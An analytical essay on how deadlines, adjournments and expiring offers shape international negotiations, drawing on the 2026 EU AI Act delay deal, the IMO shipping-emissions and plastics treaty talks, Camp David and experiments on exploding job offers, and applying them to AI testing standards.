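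The Act divides these products between two sections of its Annex I. Its high-risk rules apply directly to those in Section A, on top of the product law. For those in Section B, AI requirements come mainly through the product law. Parliament wanted to move all or some of the laws from Section A to Section B. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and a spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens demanded an end to "double regulation", as Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Nearly all the governments in the Council opposed moving the laws.

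The move also had opponents in Parliament. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, said it would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the proposal, accepted that companies should not have to meet the same requirement twice. But he warned that regulating AI through product laws could become deregulation, according to Casovan (2026) in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, hoped the structure would stay the same because changing it would invalidate some of the work already done. The attempt to give companies more time because standards were late could therefore have delayed the standards further.

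The second trilogue began on 28 April and lasted 12 hours, Reuters reporter Foo wrote. Cyprus, chairing the Council, offered Parliament a package of six changes. One would let the Commission switch off requirements of the AI Act where a product law already contained similar ones. Another would narrow the definition of a "safety component", so that fewer products counted as high-risk. According to the Council's note, Parliament briefly seemed about to accept. Parliament then said the package was not enough, and the talks broke up at about two in the morning.

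### Who would have been hurt by a missed date

Both institutions wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, so both would have failed if no new law had been in place by 2 August. Companies and public authorities using AI in hiring, credit checks or border control would have had to comply without the standards, and many had planned for a postponement. Dutch member of Parliament Kim van Sparrentak predicted "regulatory chaos" for European companies that had prepared for the rules.

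The manufacturers at the centre of the dispute had more time, because the original Act's rules for high-risk AI built into their products applied only from August 2027. Without a deal, employers and banks would face the rules sooner than makers of machines and medical devices, which may partly explain why supporters of an exemption for products were willing to hold out. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who leads the industry association DigitalEurope, even welcomed the failed session as another chance to avoid compliance costs that she estimated at up to €31 billion.

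The date also gave some leverage to those who liked the existing law. Without a deal, the original rules would apply, so companies and politicians who wanted a postponement needed the consent of people who wanted to keep the Act's structure. In most AI talks, by contrast, missing the deadline for a new treaty leaves governments without one, and the pressure falls on those who wanted it.

Negotiators had to reach a deal well before 2 August, which left them less than the three months they seemed to have. Both institutions had to formally approve any deal, and the EU had to publish the law before it could take effect. Ireland was also due to take over the Council presidency from Cyprus at the beginning of July, which could have changed the course of the talks.

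### What Parliament and the Council traded

Two days after the failed session, Cyprus asked the other governments how much further they would go. It gave them four options, from making no further concession to moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal on 7 May.

Parliament got its way on machinery. According to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026), the Commission will set requirements for AI in machines under the separate Machinery Regulation. AI that only assists users or improves performance will be exempt from the high-risk rules if it creates no health or safety risks. The Council kept the other products under the AI Act, although the Commission may set aside requirements that overlap with product law. The result is close to the 28 April package with option D added. Travers Smith expected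 some makers of medical devices to be disappointed.

Other parts of the deal were stricter than earlier drafts. Companies that claim an exemption from the high-risk rules for a system that does a narrow task must still register it. Companies may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary. They have until 2 December 2026 to add technical marks to content from existing AI systems, a transition of four months instead of the six first proposed. The deal also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The two institutions had largely agreed on this ban before the final session.

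The main result, however, was to delay safety duties. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit checks will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Until December 2027, employers can use AI to sort job applications without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reported that the new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these rules were due to apply.

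The deadline probably sped up the deal. The session failed on 29 April, and by 7 May both sides had changed their positions on the issue that had stopped them. But they had already agreed on nearly everything else, so the case is weak evidence about talks in which the parties are far apart. They could have passed the postponement by itself and left the dispute over products for later, much as the EU had done with rules on sustainability reporting in 2025. Because the two institutions kept everything in one package, the August date put pressure on them to settle that dispute too.

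The legislators who faced the deadline had the power to postpone it and did so, which may make the next deadline less effective. Companies that prepared early have seen the EU reward those that waited, and some may now expect another postponement in 2027. If enough companies don't prepare, their complaints will make another postponement more likely.

### The Uruguay Round and the American Congress

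The Uruguay Round of world trade talks, which ended with 123 participating countries, faced a deadline that most of its negotiators could not change. The talks began in 1986 and were supposed to finish in Brussels in December 1990. Ministers went home without a deal, mainly because the United States and the European Community disagreed about farm subsidies. The talks then resumed, so the 1990 deadline turned out not to be final.

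The later deadline came from American law. Congress had promised to accept or reject a trade agreement without amending it. This "fast-track" authority would cover the Uruguay Round only if the president notified Congress by 15 December 1993 that he intended to sign. If he missed that date, Congress could rewrite clauses, and other governments would have little reason to make concessions to American negotiators who could no longer promise that Congress would leave the American commitments intact. According to a negotiation column in Tufts Magazine, the leaders of the talks set deadlines to push through agreements as the authority was about to expire. The negotiators finished on 15 December.

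They did so partly by shrinking the agenda. The Americans and Europeans left their dispute over films and television unresolved, and negotiators postponed much of the work on financial services, telecommunications and shipping. The remaining agreement was still very large. It created the World Trade Organization and lowered tariffs across much of the world economy.

The same round of talks missed a soft deadline and met a hard one, so it is better evidence than most single cases, but the comparison is imperfect. The United States and the European Community had reached a first compromise on farm subsidies in November 1992, so a deal was closer in 1993 than it had been in Brussels. Congress had also renewed the authority before, so the deadline worked only because governments doubted that Congress would renew it again.

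### The pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement had a much softer deadline. In December 2021, the WHO's member states opened negotiations on preventing and responding to pandemics, with a result due at the May 2024 World Health Assembly, their annual meeting. They missed the deadline, and the Assembly gave them up to one more year, so a government that had refused to compromise faced no consequence other than more meetings.

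The Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against and 11 had abstained. The United States had stopped taking part after Trump announced in January that it would leave the WHO. The second deadline was also soft, and the negotiators met it by leaving out the details of the hardest issue.

That issue was the exchange of pathogens for medicines. Poorer countries didn't want to send dangerous viruses and their genetic data to foreign laboratories and then be among the last to get the resulting vaccines, as many had been during COVID-19. Countries with large drug companies worried about patents and the cost to manufacturers. Under the agreement's basic bargain, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, at least half as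 a donation. An annex is to specify who must take part, what the contracts will require and how quickly countries must share samples.

The member states aimed to finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2026, again with no penalty for missing the date. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 ratifications, so postponing the annex also postponed the whole agreement's legal force. This order protects the poorer countries, which don't have to commit to sharing samples before they know what they will get in return. But because no deadline forces a settlement, a government that dislikes the bargain can keep the entire agreement from taking effect by holding out over the annex.

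## When does an adjournment rescue talks?

Negotiators who run out of time can also adjourn and meet again later. In 2026, the EU's negotiators reached a deal on AI rules just nine days after a failed session, but treaty conferences often adjourn for months. Negotiators return to the same dispute unless the break has changed something, such as the text, how they negotiate, or what each government would get without a deal.

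### Suspending, adjourning and ending a session

Under the UN General Assembly's rules of procedure, which many UN conferences adapt, a delegate can move to suspend a meeting, which pauses it, or to adjourn it, which ends the sitting. The Assembly votes on either motion immediately, without debate. A delegate can also move to adjourn the debate on a single item, and then two speakers may support the motion and two may oppose it before the vote. Opponents of a proposal sometimes use this motion to avoid voting on the proposal itself.

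The terms are used more loosely for whole sessions. The Assembly's rules let it "adjourn temporarily" and resume later, which other conferences call suspending the session. When negotiators on a plastics treaty left Busan, South Korea, in December 2024 without a deal, the UN's environment agency wrote that they had adjourned (UNEP, *Plastic pollution negotiations adjourn with new text and a follow-up session planned*, 2024). Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that they had suspended the session (*Summary report, 25 November*, 2024). Both meant that the same session would continue after a break, which is also what "adjournment" means here.

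An adjourned session normally resumes with the same agenda, officers and rules of procedure. If the session ends instead, a new one has to adopt them again, which gives opponents another chance to obstruct, as Russia did in the weapons talks in 2023. If the mandate has also run out, the body that set up the talks must first agree to renew it.

### The parts of a structured adjournment

A structured adjournment has a fixed return date, a preserved text and work assigned for the break. Negotiators have to settle five things when they decide to adjourn.

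The date for resuming talks is most useful if it needs no further approval. If the parties have to confirm it later, those who don't want a deal can try to stop the talks from resuming.

The decision to adjourn also has to define the status of the text. The strongest option is to close the articles that delegates have already accepted, so that only a large majority can reopen them. The weakest is to treat the text as a starting point and let anyone change any part of it. Governments that have made concessions then risk losing what they got in return.

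A list of open issues shows what still has to be settled and makes it harder to reopen disputes that aren't on it. Someone, usually the chair or a small group, also has to draft new wording for the listed issues.

Finally, the parties need to know what they may do during the adjournment. They might be free to submit new proposals, negotiate in another forum or apply parts of the draft at home, any of which can change their positions before talks resume.

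### Five adjournments compared

| Talks | Break | Date of return, as first agreed | Text carried forward | What changed during the break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety protocol | February 1999 to January 2000 | By May 2000 | Draft protocol, with objections attached | Smaller negotiating format; world trade talks failed in Seattle | Adopted in January 2000 |
| Climate talks | November 2000 to July 2001 | During 2001 | President's proposals and draft decisions | The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol | Political agreement in July 2001 |
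| High-seas treaty | August 2022 to February 2023 | Left open | President's latest draft | Governments agreed on a global target for protected areas | Text agreed in March 2023 |
| Plastics treaty | December 2024 to August 2025 | During 2025 | Chair's draft, open to any change | Little on the main dispute | No treaty; talks continue in March 2027 |
| Shipping emissions | From October 2025 | In 12 months | Approved amendments | Governments reopened the approved text | Session not resumed; weaker outline in December 2026 |

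The successful breaks lasted six to eleven months, but the unsuccessful first break in the plastics talks lasted eight, so length does not distinguish the breaks that worked from those that failed. A firm date did not decide the result either. The shipping talks had the most precise date and missed it, while the high-seas conference adjourned without setting one and finished within seven months. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often adjournments work.

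### The biosafety protocol

In February 1999, governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, to complete a protocol on trade in living genetically modified organisms. Six exporters of farm products (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) rejected the draft. They mainly feared that they would need an importing country's advance consent to ship grain. The conference suspended its session and forwarded the draft along with the objections to it.

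Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided, changed how the governments negotiated. At consultations in Vienna that September, spokespeople for five groups of countries sat at one table, and other delegates could listen. The spokespeople didn't settle the dispute, but they narrowed it to a few questions, and Mayr used the same format when the session resumed in Montreal.

Having no deal had also become worse for the exporters. Some of them had wanted the World Trade Organization to deal with trade in modified crops, but its ministers failed to start a new round of talks in Seattle in December 1999. Europe had in effect stopped approving new modified crops, so exporters had a commercial reason to want an agreed procedure.

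The governments adopted the protocol on 29 January 2000. It requires exporters of modified seeds and other modified organisms meant for release into the environment to get the importing country's consent in advance. For grain, a statement that the shipment "may contain" modified organisms is enough, and importing countries can still decide under their own laws whether to accept it. Mayr's format probably helped the governments reach this compromise, but the Seattle trade meeting took place during the same break, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

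### The climate talks

At The Hague in November 2000, governments tried to settle the rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. They failed mainly because the EU and the United States disagreed over how much of the carbon absorbed by forests and farmland a country could count towards its target. Jan Pronk, the Dutch minister who presided, issued revised proposals during the adjournment that followed. In March 2001 the new American president, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol.

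His decision changed the bargaining power of the remaining countries. The protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36.1%, which left 63.9%. Russia, with 17.4%, could now block the protocol alone. Without Japan's 8.5%, the total would have been 55.4%, just enough, but if Canada had also stayed out, losing its 3.3% would have reduced the total to 52.1%.

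In Bonn in July 2001, the EU accepted generous forest credits for these countries, and the governments reached a political agreement. The protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it. The adjournment rescued the treaty, but the largest emitter had left it. Agreement became easier because the treaty covered less of the problem, as with a weapons treaty among willing states.

### The high-seas treaty

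In August 2022 a UN conference in New York ran out of time to agree on a treaty to protect marine life outside national waters. Governments still disagreed about how to create protected areas and how to share profits from the genes of marine organisms. Rena Lee, the Singaporean ambassador who presided, had revised the draft during the session, and the conference took up her latest version when it resumed.

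In December 2022, during the break, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. They could hardly reach that target without protected areas on the high seas, which make up almost two thirds of the ocean. They also agreed in principle to share benefits from the use of genetic data, and a similar issue was in dispute in New York.

The negotiators finished on 4 March 2023, after working through the last night and into the following evening. Lee then ruled out reopening the substance. A smaller group tidied up the legal wording, and the conference formally adopted the treaty in June. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if every effort at consensus had failed, so no government could expect to stop the treaty by itself.

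### The plastics treaty since Busan

The plastics treaty negotiators gave up the option of voting on matters of substance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that India, Russia and several other governments insisted on consensus for all such decisions when the Busan session opened, and that the delegates agreed to work that way. The main dispute was whether the treaty should limit plastic production or deal only with products and waste.

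The adjournment preserved very little of what delegates had negotiated. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Sammanfattning INC 5* (2024), delegates took the chair's draft as a starting point, but every government could still propose additions and deletions. Delegates also agreed that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Some wanted to return in the first half of 2025 to keep momentum, while others preferred July or August. They met in Geneva in August and again failed to reach consensus, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). This time they left without clear next steps, as IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance* noted.

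The chair then resigned. A one-day session in February 2026 only elected officers, including a new chair (EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*). The new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, organised the interval much more thoroughly. The New Indian Express's *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* (2026) described a series of meetings between heads of delegation and a single informal document to record their progress. Cordano told the same newspaper that delegates would take no decisions at their meeting in Nairobi that summer (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, 2026). This was meant to let them look for compromises before the next formal session in March 2027.

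Cordano's document includes wording that would leave either plastic production or production levels outside the treaty. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production growth, and the EU has said it can't accept a treaty that covers only waste, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production (KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). If both sides mean what they say, no wording on production will suit everyone, even with better preparation. The Nairobi session may show whether either side was bluffing.

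### A year's adjournment at the IMO

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved its Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. The framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. Governments still had to adopt it at an extraordinary session that October to make it binding. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year to "take a pause and choose unity". The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025).

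The result is poor evidence of how many governments wanted time for a compromise, because the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge (WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)). Adjourning also required only a simple majority of the 106 votes cast, or 54, while adopting the framework required two thirds. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than the number that voted to continue. The adjournment may therefore have saved the framework from a formal defeat.

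At first the adjournment had everything it needed to rescue the talks. IMO (2025) announced that the session would reconvene in 12 months and that experts would keep writing guidelines in the meantime. Riviera reported that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, stressed that the amendments "remain approved".

These protections weakened during the break. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework altogether, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). In late April, the regular environment committee let governments propose new amendments to the approved draft (IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026)). It also made the return on 4 December "subject to confirmation" by its next meeting (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus on global shipping* (2026)).

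A working group met in September. Observers estimated that at least two thirds of the governments supported a central system of charges and rewards, and the group firmly rejected a Japanese proposal to let shipowners choose where their payments went (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026)). But by the end of the November meeting, support had grown for paying directly into projects, and the group had not agreed on a text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and produced a summary, but some governments objected to giving it formal status, so the group did not adopt it, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

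The adjourned session never resumed. On 30 November the regular committee extended its meeting into the day reserved for that session (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)). The committee ended by approving the outline of a weaker text. The framework has two sets of emissions limits, and how much a ship pays depends on which it misses. The outline starts with a single set that would later split into two, but doesn't give the date of the split or the new targets. Companies could also invest in clean-shipping projects, and earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces this option to a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

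Dominguez has said that the talks in April 2027 will deal with the new text, not the approved framework. Under the outline, ships would first have to comply in 2030. He defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He also has a legal reason for caution, since even after adoption, objections from a third of the parties, or from states with half the world's merchant tonnage, would keep the amendments from taking effect.

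The American position may have moved slightly. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported that by December Washington was proposing a voluntary reward scheme. But this doesn't meet the demand for a mandatory charge. Tonga complained that the new paper was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session", according to Carbon Brief.

The 2025 motion also held up unrelated business. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025) noted that the session had been due to create a new area in the North Atlantic with stricter limits on air pollution from ships. Adjourning the debate on the framework alone would have let delegates finish the rest of their agenda.

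### Small groups and a single draft

More than 1,200 people registered for the IMO's working group in September 2026, according to The Maritime Executive. In a meeting that large, delegates mostly repeat official positions because everyone immediately notices any hint of flexibility. Compromises were easier to test at Mayr's table for five groups.

A small group can write a text that those outside it refuse to accept. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, leaders of about 25 countries wrote an accord, but several governments that had not taken part objected, and the full conference only took note of it. In Busan, moving the hardest issues into closed meetings led to complaints about transparency. Mayr reduced this danger in Vienna by giving every major group a spokesperson and letting others listen. A group can also send each draft to all delegations at the same time, so that nobody learns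 of it from a rival.

The small group still needs a way to draft a text. At Camp David in September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter brought together Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Their first meetings went badly, so the Americans kept the two leaders apart for most of the remaining time and wrote a draft themselves. The Americans showed it to each side separately, asked what was wrong with it, revised it and repeated the process. *Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, calls this the one-text procedure and reports 23 drafts over the 13 days.

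The mediator asks each side to criticize a draft, not to accept it. Begin could say that a clause endangered Israel's security without having to offer anything in return, and Sadat didn't have to accept an Israeli proposal. The Americans didn't ask either leader to approve the text until they thought they couldn't improve it further. By then each leader could compare a complete package with having no deal. In the earlier example of two governments with rival testing standards, the mediator's draft would replace both versions with one that neither government had written, so accepting it would look less like losing.

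Carter could provide material help as well as draft text. The United States offered to help build airbases in Israel to replace those Israel would give up in Sinai, and gave both countries large amounts of aid. Israel and Egypt signed a peace treaty in March 1979. The companion framework on Palestinian self-government, which left more of the hard questions open, never led to the arrangements it described.

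Whoever drafts the text also decides what to leave out. One campaigner told the Associated Press, in a report KSL published, that Cordano's document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list", although Cordano presents it only as a set of options. In US-China talks on AI, no third government can reward both sides as Carter could, and the US and China would each suspect a drafter aligned with the other. Engineers from both countries could more easily work together on a narrow technical text, such as the definition of an incident that must be reported.

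### What negotiators think about during a break

In *Take a Break! or Not?* (2008), the psychologists Fieke Harinck and Carsten De Dreu tested the common advice to pause when a negotiation gets stuck. Participants negotiated in pairs over several issues of differing importance to them. They could split each issue down the middle, but both would do better if each gave way on what mattered less to them. The researchers looked at how a break affected the agreements, and how that effect depended on whether the negotiators were in a cooperative or a competitive frame of mind.

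Negotiators who spent a break thinking cooperatively reached better agreements for the pair than those who spent it thinking competitively. A break did not help by itself. People can use it to look for trades, but they can also use it to rehearse their arguments and plan how to win.

Breaks in laboratory studies are short, but delegates who go home for eight months spend that time with colleagues who share their position, which probably makes competitive thinking more likely. The laboratory finding at least supports giving delegations a shared task during the break. If two governments have to run the same test on a model and compare the results, their experts will spend part of the break on a common problem. Having them write statements of their national positions is more likely to encourage competitive thinking.

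### Does a break reward those who want no deal?

Campaigners saw the IMO's postponements as a victory for opponents of the framework. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the campaign group T&E had called the postponement that spring a tactical delay by the United States and its allies. A simple calculation supports the campaigners' view. Suppose a standard would take 0.5 points a month (an invented number) from a government that opposes it. A 12-month adjournment then spares that government a loss of 6 points, even if the conference adopts the text unchanged as soon as it returns, and the government gains more if the text is weakened.

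William Zartman, a political scientist who studied how wars end, offers a way to tell when more time is likely to help. In *The Timing of Peace Initiatives* (2001), he argues that parties start serious negotiations when they are in a stalemate that hurts both of them and that neither can escape by winning, and both see a possible way out through talks. Both conditions depend on how the parties perceive their situation. Zartman considers them necessary for a settlement but not sufficient, since the parties can still fail to agree on terms.

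The shipping talks did not meet the first condition, because the governments that had pressed for delay were content to have no charge, even though shipowners complained that they could not plan their investments and island states feared for their survival. In the biosafety talks, the exporters had something to lose, because the European market was closing and the trade talks had failed. After Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining governments had to agree or risk losing a treaty they had spent years negotiating.

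The high-seas treaty fits Zartman's idea less well. Nothing suggests that its negotiators found the stalemate especially painful, and most of them wanted a treaty but disagreed about its terms. Zartman developed his idea for armed conflicts, in which the parties are harming each other. A painful stalemate may matter less in talks where nearly everyone prefers some agreement to none.

The reasoning can also become circular if an observer judges whether a stalemate hurt enough by whether the talks succeeded. Zartman therefore looks for signs beforehand, such as officials admitting that they can't win or complaining about what the deadlock is doing to them. By this test, American and Chinese leaders were not in a hurting stalemate over AI in late 2026. Trump described guardrails as desirable, but neither he nor Xi is known to have said that the lack of them was doing his country serious harm.

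Governments that want an agreement can make delay less attractive to those that don't. In the example, suppose the supporters apply the standard in their own markets during the break, and the opponent loses 0.3 points a month because its companies sell there. A year's adjournment then leaves the opponent only 2.4 points better off instead of 6. If it lost 0.5 points a month, it would gain nothing from the delay itself.

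The measures have to affect the government that is blocking the talks. The EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024. The charge gives shipowners a reason to want one global rule, but it puts little pressure on an oil exporter that opposes any such rule. For AI, testing requirements in large export markets would probably work better, because the main American and Chinese companies want to sell there.

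A government's response to the terms of an adjournment can also help show why it wants one. A government looking for a better deal loses little by agreeing to keep the settled articles closed and return on a fixed date, while one that wants no deal has a strong reason to reject both terms. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a government may sincerely regret an earlier concession, but supporters of an agreement should demand both terms before they vote for a break.

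### A specimen decision for an AI testing standard

The text below is an invented example for a conference of governments that has agreed on the purpose of an AI testing standard but not on its most sensitive provisions. The break lasts only four months because AI changes quickly. The talks resume without needing confirmation, unlike the IMO's, and the drafting method comes from Camp David. The text's last paragraph will be the hardest to get through a forum that works by consensus, because it lets supporters go ahead without the governments that object. If the forum doesn't adopt that paragraph, supporters could announce the same plan in a separate statement.

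*Illustration only: decision to suspend the second session*

1. The Conference suspends its second session on 12 March 2027 and will resume it on 12 July 2027 for ten working days, without a further decision. Only a two-thirds majority may postpone the return, once and by no more than 30 days.

2. Articles 1 to 6, on definitions, test methods and the exchange of results, remain provisionally agreed. The Conference will reopen an article only if two thirds of the participants request this in writing by 14 May.

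3. Three questions remain open: which models companies must test, which records an inspector may see, and how many days must pass between a test and the model's release.

4. The Chair will draft articles on these questions with six governments, two chosen by each of the three regional groups. The Chair will send a single draft to all participants on 16 April and a revised one on 11 June. Participants will have 21 days to explain in writing what in each draft they could not accept, and why.

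5. At least three national testing institutes, from different regional groups, will run the draft test on the same model. By 28 May they will report which records they needed and which they could do without. They will not exchange model weights.

6. During the break, participants may discuss the open questions in other forums. They may also apply Articles 1 to 6 at home, including to foreign models sold in their markets.

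7. On 21 July the Chair will put the complete text to a decision. If the Conference does not adopt it, the Chair will publish the text with each participant's position on the open articles, and any group of participants may conclude it among themselves.

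## Do expiring and conditional offers work?

Unlike an adjournment, an expiring offer reduces the time governments have to decide. The government making the offer will withdraw it or make it worse after a stated date, so the recipient has to answer before knowing whether something better will come along. In a conditional offer, a government promises to do something, but only if others make a stated commitment, which addresses the fear of acting alone.

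### When it pays to accept

Suppose country A offers country B an agreement to recognise each other's AI safety tests. The offer is worth 4 points to B, and having no deal is worth 0. If B refuses, there is a 40% chance that another group of countries makes an offer worth 7. If that offer doesn't come, A renews its own with probability *q*. (All these numbers are invented.)

Refusing therefore brings B an average of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4*q*, or 2.8 + 2.4*q* points. Accepting is worth 4 points, so it is better only if *q* is below 0.5. If B is sure the offer will lapse, refusing is worth 2.8 points and B accepts. If B sees a 75% chance of renewal, refusing is worth 4.6 points and B waits.

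The deadline helps A at B's expense. If A left the offer open, B could wait for the better one and fall back on A's if it didn't come, a strategy worth 5.2 points on average. The deadline fails if the chance of the better offer exceeds 57%, because B should then refuse even if A's offer is certain to lapse. Lippman and Mamer (2012) studied a similar situation in *Exploding Offers*, involving a buyer and a seller who has limited time. They asked when an expiring offer makes a sale more likely and found that "almost anything can occur".

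A recipient that fears ending up with nothing will accept more readily. If B values each outcome at the square root of its points, a loss from 4 to 0 hurts more than a gain from 4 to 7 helps, and B accepts whenever *q* is below 0.78. *Exploding Offers, Risk Aversion and Welfare* (Bauer, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) finds that workers' dislike of risk is enough to make expiring offers ubiquitous in a model of a job market. In that model, workers as a group would be best off if such offers were banned.

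### Would the offer really lapse?

If B refuses an expiring offer from A, A usually still prefers a deal to no deal, so it has good reason to renew the offer. B can work this out in advance and may not believe the deadline. The deadline is more believable if something outside A's control will end the offer, such as an election or the expiry of its negotiators' mandate. A government that expects to make many such offers may also let one lapse to protect its reputation for keeping deadlines.

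A can instead threaten to come back with a worse offer. In the example, B should accept the first offer if the second would be worth less than 2 points. A can carry out this threat more easily than a threat to withdraw completely, because it still gets a deal afterwards, possibly on better terms.

China made an expiring offer when it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Countries that applied by 31 March 2015 could become founding members, with extra votes and a say in the bank's rules. The United States had urged its allies to stay out, but Britain applied on 12 March, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank had 57 founding members in the end. Canada joined later without the extra votes. The deadline probably hurried some governments, though Britain's decision may have influenced the other Europeans just as much.

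### Early matches in a laboratory job market

Economists call a job offer with a very short deadline an exploding offer. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, tested how such offers affect a whole market. In each experimental market, five firms could each hire one of six applicants. The firms' quality ranged from 1 to 5 and the applicants' from 1 to 6. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their two qualities, so total earnings were highest when the best firm hired the best applicant, the second-best firm the second-best applicant, and so on.

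Each market had nine periods. Applicants received a random score in the first, fourth and seventh, and their total determined their quality, so a firm that hired before the seventh-period scores came out did not yet know how good the applicant was. Firms saw everyone's scores, while applicants saw only their own.

The experiment had three versions. In one, firms could make exploding offers, and applicants could not back out of an acceptance. In another, firms had to leave their offers open. In the third, firms could make exploding offers, but applicants could back out of an acceptance by giving up one point. Students at Harvard Business School played 20 markets in a row under one of these sets of rules.

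The first five markets were similar across versions, but behaviour diverged as the students gained experience. With exploding offers and binding acceptances, the first hire came before the final scores in every one of the last five markets of each session, and in 71% of those markets it came after only one score. When firms had to leave offers open, 77% of the markets had no acceptance until the final scores were known. When applicants could back out, the figure was 60%, counting only acceptances that lasted.

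The early hires led to poor matches. With exploding offers, the best firm earned 16% less than it did with open offers, while the second-weakest earned 45% more. Total earnings fell much less, from 96% of the maximum with open offers to 93% with exploding ones, though even random hiring would have achieved 75%. Exploding offers mainly shifted gains from the strongest firms and applicants to weaker ones.

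A similar shift could happen among governments competing to spread their own versions of an AI testing standard. A government whose version would lose in an open comparison has the most to gain from a quick signature. The countries that sign would be choosing before anyone had tried the tests, like a firm that hires after seeing one score.

Niederle and Roth also helped to fix a real market. American hospitals had been hiring trainee gastroenterologists almost two years before the jobs began, often with offers that expired quickly. The profession wanted a central matching system that ran one year before the jobs began, but hospitals feared that rivals would hire the best candidates before the match. The professional organisations therefore let anyone who had accepted an early offer withdraw from it and enter the match. In 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part.

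The equivalent in a treaty is a right to leave for a better agreement. This right would make a rushed signature less harmful, but it would also make the signature less valuable to the other members.

Despite the case against short deadlines, Niederle and Roth point out that exploding offers can help when there is too little time to make all the offers a market needs. A government that must find several partners one after another may have the same problem, since each slow answer delays its next offer.

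### Retaliation after acceptance

An expiring offer can also harm the relationship that follows. In *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way*, Lau, Bart and colleagues (2014) had participants play an employer who chose between an exploding offer and one that let the candidate first find out whether a better job would arrive. A candidate who accepted could then raise or lower the employer's earnings. Many employers chose the exploding offer and ended up substantially worse off, mainly because candidates who accepted it took revenge.

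INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the INSEAD business school, cites an early account of this research in which 102 MBA students played one game for cash. If the candidate accepted the employer's offer, each got €80. A candidate who turned down an exploding offer had a 50% chance of €200 and otherwise got nothing. A candidate who accepted then had to either add €40 to the employer's earnings or subtract €40 from them, and neither choice changed the candidate's own earnings.

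Candidates punished 55% of the exploding offers they had accepted but 10% of the extended ones, so an accepted exploding offer was worth an average of €76 to the employer, compared with €112 for an extended one. In a second game with a more general group of participants, the punishment rates were 39% and 6%.

Only 32% of the MBA students accepted an exploding offer. Refusing was worth €100 on average and accepting only €80, so the students had reason to refuse even if they felt no resentment. The employers seem to have misjudged their candidates. Participants who would have accepted an exploding offer themselves were more likely to make one, apparently because they assumed that others would react as they did. Fewer employers made exploding offers after Lau and colleagues encouraged them to think through the possible outcomes, including retaliation.

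### From job offers to treaties

The acceptance calculation applies best to governments, because it assumes only that the recipient compares its prospects if it accepts with its prospects if it refuses. The finding that early commitments waste information also seems likely to hold for AI, where tests are still changing.

The effects may not be the same size in AI talks as in job markets. A job market has many employers and candidates, while talks on frontier AI may involve only two governments that matter, and neither can easily find a substitute for the other. A candidate can accept within minutes, but a government may need approval from several ministries and a legislature, so it might have to let an offer with a short deadline lapse even if it liked the terms. A public ultimatum can also make acceptance look like surrender at home.

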